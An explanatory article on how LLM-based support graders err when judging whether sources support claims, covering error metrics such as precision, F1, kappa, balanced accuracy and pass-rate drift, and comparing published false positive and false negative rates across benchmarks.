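# False positives and false negatives when language models judge whether a claim is supported by its source

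## What a support grader does

A support grader is a model that reads a claim and a source and judges whether the source supports the claim. Developers use graders to check text that language models write from documents, such as summaries, answers based on search results and research reports with citations. Language models sometimes add statements that are not in the documents or mix up the documents' contents. People call this hallucination, but they also use the word for other failures, such as getting a fact wrong when answering from memory. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the launch post for a public benchmark of graders, uses a narrower term, grounded factuality, for whether a given text logically supports a statement.

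Graders accept some claims that the source does not support and reject some that it does. Both kinds of error carry over into anything built on their verdicts, such as a published score, a filter or a reward for training another model.

### From a text to a list of claims

Grading starts by splitting the text into claims, and the simplest unit is the sentence. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, write the task as a function $M(D, c)$ that equals 1 when document $D$ supports claim $c$ and 0 when it does not. If a sentence comes with several documents, they take the maximum of $M$ over them, so one supporting document is enough. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, describe the same method for graders that can only take in short texts. The pipeline splits a long document into chunks, and the claim passes if any single chunk supports it.

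A sentence often contains more than one fact. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a model summarised an interview about air travel by writing that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. That sentence contains four facts: what the airlines think about weather, what they think about labor, and the experts' disagreement on each. In the transcript, the speaker who disagrees with the airlines accepts their point about weather and disputes only the one about labor. The experts' disagreement about weather is therefore unsupported, which makes the whole sentence unsupported. To see this, a grader has to separate the facts, check each one, and combine remarks from different parts of the interview.

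Some pipelines explicitly split the text into small facts and send each one to the grader separately. In FActScore, an earlier test of factual accuracy, biographies of 110 to 150 words break down into 26 to 41 facts each, so checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls per biography. Sentences that open with "she" or "this" may also need rewriting so that they make sense alone, which researchers call decontextualization.

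The pipeline may then combine the verdicts into one for the whole response. Godbole and Jia pass a response only if every claim in it passes. Other systems don't split the response into claims. In Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), the grader reads an entire long answer alongside its document and decides whether all of the answer is grounded in the document.

### Supported and true

A source supports a claim when everything in the claim either appears in the source or follows from it, whether or not the claim is true.

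The Scottish mathematician James Gregory worked with Taylor series before Brook Taylor published on them, as Gonzalez-Zugasti (2019) mentions in *Taylor and Maclaurin Series*, a set of university lecture slides. But if a writer cites the Taylor series section of OpenStax's free calculus textbook for this claim, the correct verdict is "unsupported", even if the grader's training data includes the history of mathematics. That section gives definitions, theorems and exercises. Its only reference to Taylor's life is a pointer to biographies on another website, and it does not mention Gregory.

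A false claim can also be fully supported by its source. According to the same slides, Gregory was working on these series when Taylor was only a few years old, but Gregory died in 1675 and Taylor was born in 1685. A support grader should still accept a claim that repeats this error and cites the slides, because checking whether the source is correct is a separate task.

### One claim from start to finish

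In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a long report full of citations, planted errors in it and ran graders on it. One planted error is a claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum of terms for approximating functions near a point, which cites the OpenStax calculus textbook.

A parser first extracts each claim from the report along with its link. A short program then requests the link and counts it as accessible if the server responds normally, which takes no language model. Next, a model receives the claim and the text of the page and judges whether the page is relevant. Suppose the claim is that a Taylor series is a finite sum, and the link leads to a textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series, so the relevance score is 1. In a separate call, the model gets the same material and the harder task of judging whether the page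 supports the specific facts in the claim. It is instructed to give a 1 if the page supports them and a 0 if the page contradicts them, lacks them or makes them impossible to verify. The textbook defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum, so the support score is 0, and the model adds a line explaining that the claim says finite where the textbook says infinite.

A citation can be relevant to a claim without supporting it. In the whole test report, 79.3% of the citations are relevant to their claims but only 18.4% support them. Leung and colleagues created this gap on purpose.

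The planted claim also closely resembles a real mistake. The OpenStax section examines whether a Taylor series converges by looking at its partial sums, which are "finite polynomials, known as Taylor polynomials", and then uses those polynomials to approximate functions near a point. So the claim would be correct about a Taylor polynomial, and almost every word of it has a match on the page. A grader that relied on shared vocabulary could easily mark it as supported.

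The address that Leung and colleagues print leads to volume 1 of the textbook, but the definition is in section 6.3 of volume 2, where College of Charleston's *Section 6.3 Taylor and Maclaurin Series* directs students. A grader given only a page without the definition should still score support as 0, because missing evidence and contrary evidence lead to the same verdict. The example is a weaker test of whether the grader used the page, because the claim is also false and a model that knows calculus could reject it from memory. The claim about Gregory does not have this problem, since a model relying on memory would tend to accept it even though the page does not support it.

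### Two verdicts or three

Many graders return one of two verdicts, supported or unsupported. Human annotators often use a finer scale that includes partial support. The sentence about the airlines would be rated partially supported, because the source supports three of its four facts. Some scales also distinguish a source that contradicts the claim from one that doesn't address it. Tang, Laban and Durrett drop that distinction because contradictions are rare in their data.

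Calculating error rates requires yes-or-no verdicts, so researchers must decide how to count partial support, and they do not agree. *MiniCheck* counts every partial verdict as unsupported. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) are at least as strict in *GauntletScore*, an evaluation of a checker that their own company sells. Their system grades claims as "Confirmed", "Probably true", "Leans true" and several lower levels, and only "Confirmed" counts as supported. Leung and colleagues, by contrast, count any score of 0.5 or more as a pass, so a half-supported claim passes. They told their six labelling models to return 0 or 1, but the models sometimes returned 0.5. Of the 378 decisions on which the models disagreed, 29% included at least one such score.

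This choice changes what counts as a mistake. If annotators label the airline sentence "partial", a grader that accepts it is wrong under the first rule but right under the last. Error rates from studies with different rules are therefore not directly comparable, at least where partial support is common.

### Kinds of grader

Entailment models came first. They are trained on pairs of short texts, labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. To use one as a grader, a developer enters the source as the first text and the claim as the second, and treats every result except "follows" as unsupported. Tang, Laban and Durrett argue that these models perform poorly on claims that contain several facts and on evidence spread over several sentences.

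Their remedy was a small checker trained specifically for this task on examples that GPT-4 helped write. The method first breaks a claim into small facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, then writes a document that incorporates all the sentences. A second document leaves out one sentence, and an automatic check confirms that it no longer fully supports the claim. The training data therefore pairs the same claim with a document that supports it and a nearly identical one that does not.

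A base model with 770 million parameters, trained on 163,000 entailment examples, averaged 61.4 on the benchmark described below, where guessing scores 50. When trained instead on 35,000 examples, 14,000 of them from the new recipe, the same base model averaged 74.7. GPT-4 averaged 75.3, but it cost $107 to run on the 13,000 test claims, compared with $0.24 for the smaller model.

GPT-4 in that comparison is a prompted general model, an ordinary chat model that gets the source, the claim and an instruction, with no special training. Leung and colleagues also use graders of this kind, as does Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding*, which averages the verdicts of Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to offset any tendency models have to favor answers from their own family. A general model can explain its verdict in words, which the small checkers do not do.

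In 2026 several companies released decision models, which take in text like a chat model but return numbers. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes the first product under that label, TypeSafe AI's Jev. The user supplies a document and a yes-or-no statement, and Jev returns its confidence that the statement is true as a number between 0 and 1. A chat model can also give a confidence, but only by generating it as text. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, stress that a decision model attaches its probability directly to a fixed list of answers. According to Hobbs and Hinson, decision models from five companies held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November 2026.

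Entailment models and small checkers also produce a score, so a developer must choose a threshold, usually 0.5, above which a claim counts as supported.

### Naming the two errors

With "supported" as the positive class, a false positive is an unsupported claim that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a supported claim that it rejects. Accepting the claim about the finite Taylor series is a false positive. The claim that cutting off a Taylor series after a fixed number of terms leaves a polynomial follows from the textbook, so rejecting it because its wording differs is a false negative.

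Leung and colleagues and Godbole and Jia treat "supported" as the positive case. Studies of hallucination detection often treat a hallucination as the positive case, so a false positive is a supported sentence flagged as a hallucination. A single paper can use both conventions. *MiniCheck* gives supported claims the value 1, but says in its introduction that a low false positive rate is needed because most generated statements are correct. That reason only makes sense if a false positive is a correct statement flagged as wrong. All the rates below treat "supported" as positive, and rates from papers that count the other way have been converted.

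### LLM-AggreFact

Much of the evidence about graders comes from LLM-AggreFact. Tang, Laban and Durrett assembled it from ten existing datasets of claims, documents and human labels, and the maintainers later added an eleventh, RAGTruth. The test set now has 29,320 claims.

| Dataset | Claims and their sources | Original verdicts | Test claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | two | 558 | 90% |
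| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | two | 558 | 51% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | two | 726 | 76% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of city council meetings | two | 772 | 81% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia claims and the pages they cite | three | 358 | 31% |
| REVEAL | Reasoning steps and Wikipedia paragraphs | three | 1,710 | 23% |
| ClaimVerify | Search engine answers and the pages they cite | two | 1,088 | 73% |
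| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from model answers | four | 1,566 | 24% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions from specialists | three | 3,702 | 80% |
| LFQA | Long answers to everyday questions | three | 1,911 | 59% |
| RAGTruth | Summaries, answers and text written from data | word-level marks | 16,371 | 92% |

For the datasets with three or four verdicts, only the top one (such as "supported" or "complete") counts as supported. Most entries are single sentences, but AggreFact-CNN treats a whole summary, 3.2 sentences on average, as one claim.

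Tang, Laban and Durrett wanted mistakes that models make without being told to, so they left out datasets in which a model had been instructed to insert errors. The planted errors of Leung and colleagues would not have qualified. They also left out FActScore, whose annotators may have looked at different articles from the ones the grader would see. If so, the labels would not show whether the grader's documents support the claim.

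The leaderboard scores each dataset by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. The overall score is the unweighted mean across the eleven datasets. A grader that accepts everything scores 50, although it would be right on 78% of the claims. This method also gives some claims far more weight than others. RAGTruth holds 56% of the claims but contributes one eleventh of the overall score. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the overall score by about 0.08 points, roughly 265 times as much as changing the verdict on a supported claim in RAGTruth.

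## How the two errors are counted

Researchers measure a grader by running it on claims that already have a reference label, which is a verdict (usually a human's) that they treat as correct. Each claim then counts as a false positive (FP), a false negative (FN), a true positive (TP), which is a supported claim that the grader accepts, or a true negative (TN), which is an unsupported claim that it rejects.

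The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of supported claims that the grader accepts, TP/(TP + FN). The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, TN/(TN + FP). The false negative rate (FNR) is 1 − TPR, and the false positive rate (FPR) is 1 − TNR. Each rate uses only one kind of claim, so adding supported claims to a test set does not by itself change any of the four. Most other scores also depend on the base rate, the share of claims that really are supported, which can make them misleading.

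### Fourteen judges that accept most bad feedback

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found two very unequal rates. In the study, language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Human experts marked each piece of feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Of the 5,973 pieces, 453 were invalid, or about 7.6%.

Fourteen models then judged the feedback. Each judge saw the assignment, the student's program, a corrected program and the test results. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this combination of a high TPR and a low TNR "agreeableness bias". More than a quarter of the invalid pieces were accepted by all fourteen judges.

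The judges in this study had to work out what a program does and whether the advice about it was right, not whether a source supports a claim. Jain and colleagues leave other domains to future work, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The rates are still useful to illustrate the arithmetic. The table applies a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% to 4,000 pieces of feedback, with "valid" in place of "supported".

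| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3,552 (TP) | 148 (FN) | 3,700 |
| Invalid | 225 (FP) | 75 (TN) | 300 |
| Total | 3,777 | 223 | 4,000 |

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is (3,552 + 75)/4,000, or about 91%, even though three quarters of the bad feedback is wrongly accepted. A program that accepted everything would have an accuracy of 92.5%.

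The table has no cell for verdicts that are missing or do not match the requested format, which made up 9.7% of the verdicts in the study. Counting them as rejections raises both the false negative rate and the true negative rate, while dropping them means the rates cover only the items with a valid verdict.

### What the common scores leave out

Of the fourteen judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, 53.5%, and the lowest TPR, 83.8%. The next table compares it with the typical judge and with a program that accepts everything, again assuming that 7.5% of the feedback is invalid.

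| Score | Typical judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 96% | 83.8% | 100% |
| TNR | 25% | 53.5% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 90.7% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Precision | 94.0% | 95.7% | 92.5% |
| F1 | 95.0% | 89.4% | 96.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 60.5% | 68.7% | 50% |
| Pass-rate drift | +1.9 points | −11.5 points | +7.5 points |

Which judge ranks first depends on the score used. The program that reads nothing has the highest accuracy and F1, the typical judge has the highest kappa by a small margin, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision and balanced accuracy.

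**Precision** is the share of accepted claims that are supported, TP/(TP + FP). It matters to anyone who will see only the claims a grader accepts. But when nearly all the claims are supported, almost any grader has high precision, and one that accepts everything has a precision equal to the base rate, the share of all claims that are supported. Precision also doesn't count the supported claims that the grader rejects, so a grader that accepts a single claim and gets it right has a precision of 100%.

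**F1** combines precision and TPR in one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so a judge gets no direct credit for rejecting bad claims. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. For the same verdicts, the typical judge has an F1 of 95% when "valid" is the positive class and 29% when "invalid" is.

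Two graders with similar F1 scores can also err in opposite directions, one accepting too many claims and the other too few. In the citation test by Leung and colleagues, about 115 of 624 claims were supported. GPT-5.4-mini had an F1 of 0.671 and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.649, a difference well within the margin of error. But GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18.3% of the supported claims, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47.0%. These figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini made about 71 false positives and 21 false negatives, and GPT-OSS-120B made about 12 false positives and 54 false negatives.

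**Cohen's kappa** compares the observed agreement between grader and reference labels, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall pass rate:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Because kappa corrects for chance, the program that accepts everything scores 0 despite its 92.5% accuracy. Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa even for strong models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. For every judge, raw agreement with humans exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. Part of that gap may come from ties, which the paper leaves out of the raw agreement.

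Kappa drops when one label is rare, even if the grader's TPR and TNR stay the same. A grader with a TPR and TNR of 90% has a kappa of 0.80 if half the claims are supported, but only 0.24 if 98% are. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, reports that Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 against human labels on one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. It attributes most such low scores to the rarity of those violations, since a few disagreements on rare cases are enough to pull kappa below zero. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason.

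*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) objects to kappa for a different reason. Kappa computes chance agreement from each rater's own pass rate, which partly adjusts away any difference between the two rates, and a test of a grader should detect that difference. The paper prefers Scott's pi, which computes chance agreement from the raters' combined pass rate.

**Balanced accuracy**, the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard's score, averages TPR and TNR, so it does not depend on the base rate and stays the same if the two classes swap names. Collot and colleagues recommend it for choosing between judges, because it is a rescaled version of Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

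$$J = TPR + TNR - 1 = 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1$$

If a judge has the same error rates on two systems' outputs, the gap it measures between their scores is J times the true gap. The typical judge in the feedback study has a J of 0.21, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as about 2 points.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75% of them, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked models best, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. But they drew each judge's TPR and FPR at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the simulated judges were worse than guessing. The advantage could be different among real judges, which are more alike.

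Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which error a judge makes more often. The typical judge scores 60.5%. A judge with the two error rates swapped would get the same score, even though it would reject three quarters of the good feedback and be right on only 30% of the items. Collot and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend looking at each error rate as well.

### Pass-rate drift

Pass-rate drift is the share of claims the grader accepts minus the base rate. A positive value means the grader is lenient overall, and a negative value means it is strict overall.

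If a share $b$ of the claims is supported, the grader accepts TPR of those and FPR of the rest:

$$\text{pass rate} = b \cdot TPR + (1-b) \cdot FPR$$

This relation is much older than language models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) links it to work by Rogan and Gladen from 1978. Subtracting $b$ and writing TPR as 1 − FNR gives

$$\text{drift} = (1-b) \cdot FPR - b \cdot FNR$$

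Drift is the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives, divided by the number of claims. For the typical judge, this is (225 − 148)/4,000, or +1.9 percentage points. The judge passes 75% of the bad feedback, but its overall pass rate is almost right because the 148 good pieces it rejects offset most of the 225 bad ones it accepts.

Errors cancelled in the same way in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where a model checked whether recommended items exist in a catalog. The model made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, so 24 verdicts were wrong, but the drift was only −4 points. A small drift therefore shows that a reported average is close to the truth, but not whether any single verdict is reliable.

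The base rate determines how much each error rate counts. When 92.5% of the items are valid, one point of FNR changes the drift about twelve times as much as one point of FPR. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, wrongly accepted 46.5% of the invalid feedback (its FPR) and wrongly rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback (its FNR), yet at this base rate it is strict overall by 11.5 points.

Jain and colleagues report that their judges generally overestimated how much feedback was valid. But the largest error by any judge was an underestimate, on feedback from Qwen Coder Plus. Experts found 92.8% of that feedback valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%.

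### Separating skill from leaning

Both error rates depend on how well a grader can tell good claims from bad ones, and on whether it tends to accept or reject a claim when it can't tell. Thakur and colleagues propose a simple method that works for any yes-or-no grader to separate these two factors. They had eleven language models judge answers to 400 trivia questions against lists of correct answers, not against source documents.

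Suppose that a grader judges properly with probability $P_c$. The rest of the time it accepts with probability $P_+$, whether or not the claim is good. Thakur and colleagues write that in those cases the judge "effectively flips a coin", although the coin can be weighted. A supported claim then passes either because the grader judged it properly or because the coin came up "accept". The same reasoning applies to rejecting an unsupported claim:

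$$TPR = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+$$

$$TNR = P_c + (1-P_c)(1-P_+)$$

Adding the two lines gives TPR + TNR = 1 + $P_c$, so

$$P_c = TPR + TNR - 1$$

This is Youden's J again. It follows that 1 − $P_c$ equals FPR + FNR. The first line of the model implies that FPR = (1 − $P_c$)$P_+$, because an unsupported claim passes only when the grader is guessing and the guess is "accept". Therefore

$$P_+ = \frac{FPR}{FPR + FNR}$$

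The formulas in *Judging the Judges* look different because the paper defines the true positive and true negative rates as shares of all answers. Dividing these rates by the shares of correct and incorrect answers, respectively, gives the versions above.

Putting these into the drift formula gives

$$\text{drift} = (1-P_c)(P_+ - b)$$

The grader guesses on a share 1 − $P_c$ of the claims. It accepts a share $P_+$ of those claims, and a share $b$ of them, the base rate, is actually supported. The grader is therefore lenient overall only if $P_+$ is higher than $b$.

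Thakur and colleagues compare $P_+$ with 0.5 instead, and conclude that most of their judges are lenient because $P_+$ is well above 0.5. But a value above 0.5 only means that the FPR is higher than the FNR. GPT-4 Turbo, with a $P_+$ of 0.69, looks lenient by their standard, but it was slightly strict, accepting 68.6% of the answers when human judges accepted 69.8% on average.

The formula can also be used to check the published numbers. Llama 3 70B had a $P_c$ of 0.87 and a $P_+$ of 0.90, which imply a drift of +2.6 points, and its average score was 2.7 points above the human one. The prediction is within 0.3 points of the actual difference for five of the eleven judges and within about one point for GPT-4 Turbo. For the other five, it is off by 5 to 21 points. Since the formula follows from the definitions, these errors suggest that the published parameters and scores do not describe the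 same set of verdicts. The worst mismatch is for JudgeLM, whose published $P_+$ of 0.19 would make it very strict, but which gave higher scores than the humans did to eight of the nine models it judged.

The split describes a pattern of errors and does not show what happens inside a model. It converts two measured rates into two other numbers, so it fits any grader that does better than chance, whether or not the grader ever guesses. Hill and Windmann (2014), in *Examining Event-Related Potential (ERP) Correlates of Decision Bias in Recognition Memory Judgments*, apply the same algebra to people judging whether they have seen a word before. They note that different mental processes can produce the same change in the bias measure, and they used recordings of brain activity to look for a difference.

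Signal-detection theory describes the same two rates in another way. It assumes that a grader has a continuous amount of evidence for each claim and accepts when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies this theory to language models, gives the formulas

$$d' = z(TPR) - z(FPR), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(TPR) + z(FPR)\right)$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Here $d'$ measures how well the grader separates the two kinds of claim, and $c$ measures how strict its threshold is.

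The two models predict different effects from making a grader stricter. Suppose a developer lowers the typical feedback judge's FPR from 75% to 25% without changing its skill. Its TPR would fall from 96% to 46% under the coin model, but only to about 66% under signal-detection theory. The developer can't tell which model is correct from one pair of rates and would have to measure the grader again at the stricter setting.

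### One grader on two datasets

The difference between a high false positive rate and overall leniency is easiest to see when the same grader runs on two datasets. Hobbs and Hinson report rates for one of the models in their checker, a commercial decision model they call Reader A. The table compares its verdicts on the interview summaries of TofuEval-MediaSum with its verdicts on RAGTruth. The first four rows come from their results, and the others are calculated from them.

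| | TofuEval-MediaSum | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 726 | 16,371 |
| Supported claims | 554 (76.3%) | 15,102 (92.2%) |
| TPR | 97.7% | 92.7% |
| TNR | 47.1% | 78.9% |
| False positives | 91 | about 270 |
| False negatives | 13 | about 1,100 |
| Share of claims accepted | 87% | 87% |
| Pass-rate drift | +10.7 points | −5.1 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 85.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.55 |
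| $P_c$ | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| $P_+$ | 0.96 | 0.74 |

On the interview summaries, Reader A accepts more than half of the unsupported claims and rejects almost no supported ones, so it is lenient by about 11 points. On RAGTruth, it accepts 21% of the unsupported claims and rejects only 7% of the supported ones, but it is strict by about 5 points. This is because RAGTruth has about twelve supported claims for every unsupported one, so Reader A wrongly rejects about four times as many claims as it wrongly accepts.

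A high false positive rate is therefore not the same as overall leniency. Over-endorsement, the tendency to accept unsupported claims, depends only on the false positive rate, and Reader A shows it on both datasets. Whether Reader A is lenient or strict overall also depends on its false negative rate and the share of claims that are supported. With its RAGTruth error rates, it would be lenient on any set with fewer than 74% supported claims, and by about 7 points on an evenly split set.

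Kappa is almost the same on the two datasets, although Reader A separates supported from unsupported claims much better on RAGTruth. Reader A also accepts 87% of the claims in each dataset, so a developer who saw only that figure might think the two sets of texts equally reliable. By the human labels, however, 24% of the claims in one dataset are unsupported, compared with 8% in the other.

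## How often graders err in each direction

Published measurements differ on which error is more common. On LLM-AggreFact, two commercial decision models accept about a third of the unsupported claims and reject about a tenth of the supported ones. In the citation test by Leung and colleagues, eight language models accept only 2% to 14% of the unsupported claims but reject 18% to 47% of the supported ones. The choice of model explains only part of this gap, because the same model can be lenient in one study and strict in another.

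### Graders that accept too much

Godbole and Jia ran five graders on LLM-AggreFact's validation set. Two were early-2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other three were small checkers from the MiniCheck series, including Bespoke-7B, which at its release shared the top of the leaderboard with GPT-4 Turbo. Newer models have since replaced all five, so these results are mainly useful as a baseline.

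Godbole and Jia count RAGTruth's four parts separately, for a total of 14 datasets. They report that the true negative rate was more than 10 points below the true positive rate on 9 of them. They don't say which grader this count refers to, and their error rates show that it varies heavily by grader. The gap exceeds 10 points on 11 datasets for GPT-4 Turbo, on 7 each for Bespoke-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and on 6 and 3 for the two smallest checkers. On average, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 34% of unsupported claims and rejected 12% of supported ones. MiniCheck-RoBERTa had the smallest gap and was slightly strict, accepting 24% of unsupported claims and rejecting 29% of supported ones.

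Two graders with similar overall scores can differ in how often they err in each direction. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-7B had balanced accuracies of 60.8% and 60.0%. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-7B accepted 53% and rejected 67%.

In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson published results for newer models on all 29,320 test claims. They tested two commercial decision models, which they call Readers A and B. They gave each model the claim with its whole document and counted a confidence of 0.5 or more as "supported". Averaged over the eleven datasets, the models accepted 88% to 89% of the supported claims and rejected 66% to 67% of the unsupported ones.

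The table shows both error rates for these two models and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's figures come from the validation set, so small differences between it and the other two mean little.

| Dataset | GPT-4 Turbo FPR | GPT-4 Turbo FNR | Reader A FPR | Reader A FNR | Reader B FPR | Reader B FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 71.2% | 2.2% | 63.2% | 2.6% | 66.7% | 1.8% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 59.3% | 3.7% | 52.9% | 2.3% | 57.0% | 3.1% |
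| ExpertQA | 46.9% | 31.5% | 48.7% | 29.9% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| ClaimVerify | 46.7% | 7.1% | 44.8% | 8.1% | 41.8% | 9.4% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 29.8% | 7.8% | 35.3% | 2.7% | 39.3% | 2.7% |
| LFQA | 27.2% | 6.9% | 24.8% | 5.4% | 19.1% | 6.6% |
| WiCE | 25.6% | 14.8% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 23.1% | 13.5% |
| AggreFact-XSum | 21.4% | 27.7% | 24.9% | 23.5% | 37.7% | 15.1% |
| RAGTruth | 23.1–35.3% | 4.7–16.9% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 16.7% | 7.5% |
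| REVEAL | 16.1% | 7.5% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% | 2.2% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 14.5% | 25.6% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 10.8% | 28.7% |
| Mean | 34.1% | 12.1% | 33.4% | 10.9% | 33.7% | 11.6% |

The three means are almost identical, although more than two years separate GPT-4 Turbo from the decision models. The rates also rise and fall together from one dataset to the next. All three graders accept most of the unsupported claims in AggreFact-CNN, where each claim is a whole news summary and the error is often one wrong detail, such as a time, a quantity or two sides swapped. On FactCheck-GPT, all three reject a larger share of the supported claims than they accept of the unsupported ones. For these graders, error rates depend more on the dataset than on the model. Mistakes in the human labels could produce some of this shared pattern.

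The AggreFact-CNN figures are the most extreme, but they are also the least certain because they come from only 57 unsupported summaries. Reader A caught 21 of them and Reader B caught 19.

Hobbs and Hinson sell a checker that combines three models, including these two, and their paper compares it with each of the two alone. They therefore have an interest in showing what single models miss, and they also wrote the models' instruction. But the balanced accuracies they measured, 77.9% and 77.3%, are close to the 78.5% to 79.5% that the leaderboard lists for the top five decision models, so the comparison is unlikely to be badly unfair. A different instruction could still have shifted the balance between false positives and false negatives. Their checker is less lenient than either model, accepting 23% of unsupported claims and rejecting 18% of supported ones.

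### Graders that reject too much

In a citation test published in July 2026, Leung and colleagues found the opposite balance of errors. They used 624 pairs of claims and cited pages from one long report on 25 topics, and introduced 19 kinds of error into about 60% of the claims. The eight graders rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest errors, such as crediting a finding to the wrong person or understating a number, and nearly 100% of the claims whose meaning had been reversed. But they also rejected many of the 115 supported claims.

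Leung and colleagues give figures for only the lowest and highest false negative rates and show the rest in a chart. But only one set of counts for each grader fits the published F1 and kappa, so we can calculate both its false positive and false negative rates.

| Grader | Unsupported claims accepted (of 509) | FPR | Supported claims rejected (of 115) | FNR | Pass-rate drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
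| GPT-OSS-120B | 12 | 2.4% | 54 | 47.0% | −6.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2.0% | 52 | 45.2% | −6.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 2.6% | 42 | 36.5% | −4.6 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 25 | 4.9% | 38 | 33.0% | −2.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 2.9% | 37 | 32.2% | −3.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53 | 10.4% | 23 | 20.0% | +4.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 49 | 9.6% | 22 | 19.1% | +4.3 points |
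| GPT-5.4-mini | 71 | 13.9% | 21 | 18.3% | +8.0 points |

Every grader rejected supported claims at a higher rate than it accepted unsupported ones. Anthropic's and Google's larger models were stricter than their small ones, which accepted several times as many unsupported claims.

These false negative rates rest on little data, since they come from one document and each supported claim counts for almost a percentage point. Six language models proposed the labels, including two of the graders being tested, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6. A person then reviewed every label and settled disagreements among the models. If the labeling models were too lenient, some of the rejections counted as errors would be correct.

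*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the labeling problem. Its benchmark mostly tests whether peer reviewers' statements match the paper under review, but one part contains 500 claims taken directly from the papers. All 500 are supported by construction, so every rejection is a false negative. This part measures only false negatives, so a program that accepted every claim would get a perfect score.

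Each grader judged the claims in three settings: with the full paper, with ten passages that a search program picked, and with the exact paragraph the claim came from. The table shows the share of claims each grader rejected.

| Grader | Full paper | Ten retrieved passages | Exact paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 13.4% | 9.6% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.8% | 14.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.6% | 15.6% | 14.0% |
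| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7% | 14.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 18.6% | 12.8% |

When given the full paper, the graders wrongly rejected between an eighth and two fifths of the claims. When given the right paragraph, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini rejected almost none, so most of their errors came from failing to find the evidence or to connect it with the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the two small Qwen models still rejected 13% to 18%.

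o4-mini's low rejection rate in the last column also suggests that few of the 500 claims are mislabeled. This inference depends on o4-mini's judgment, since a lenient grader would accept mislabeled claims too.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues read 150 of the errors, 30 from each grader, all from the setting with retrieved passages. In 55% of them, the grader had the right passage but withheld full support because it could not find one detail there, such as an exact count. GPT-5-mini, for instance, would not confirm one claim because it could not find the exact score the claim quoted, 44.91%. In another 36%, the search program had not found the right passage. Those verdicts were correct for the text the grader saw, so they are errors of the whole system rather than of the grader. The remaining 9% were answers in a broken format.

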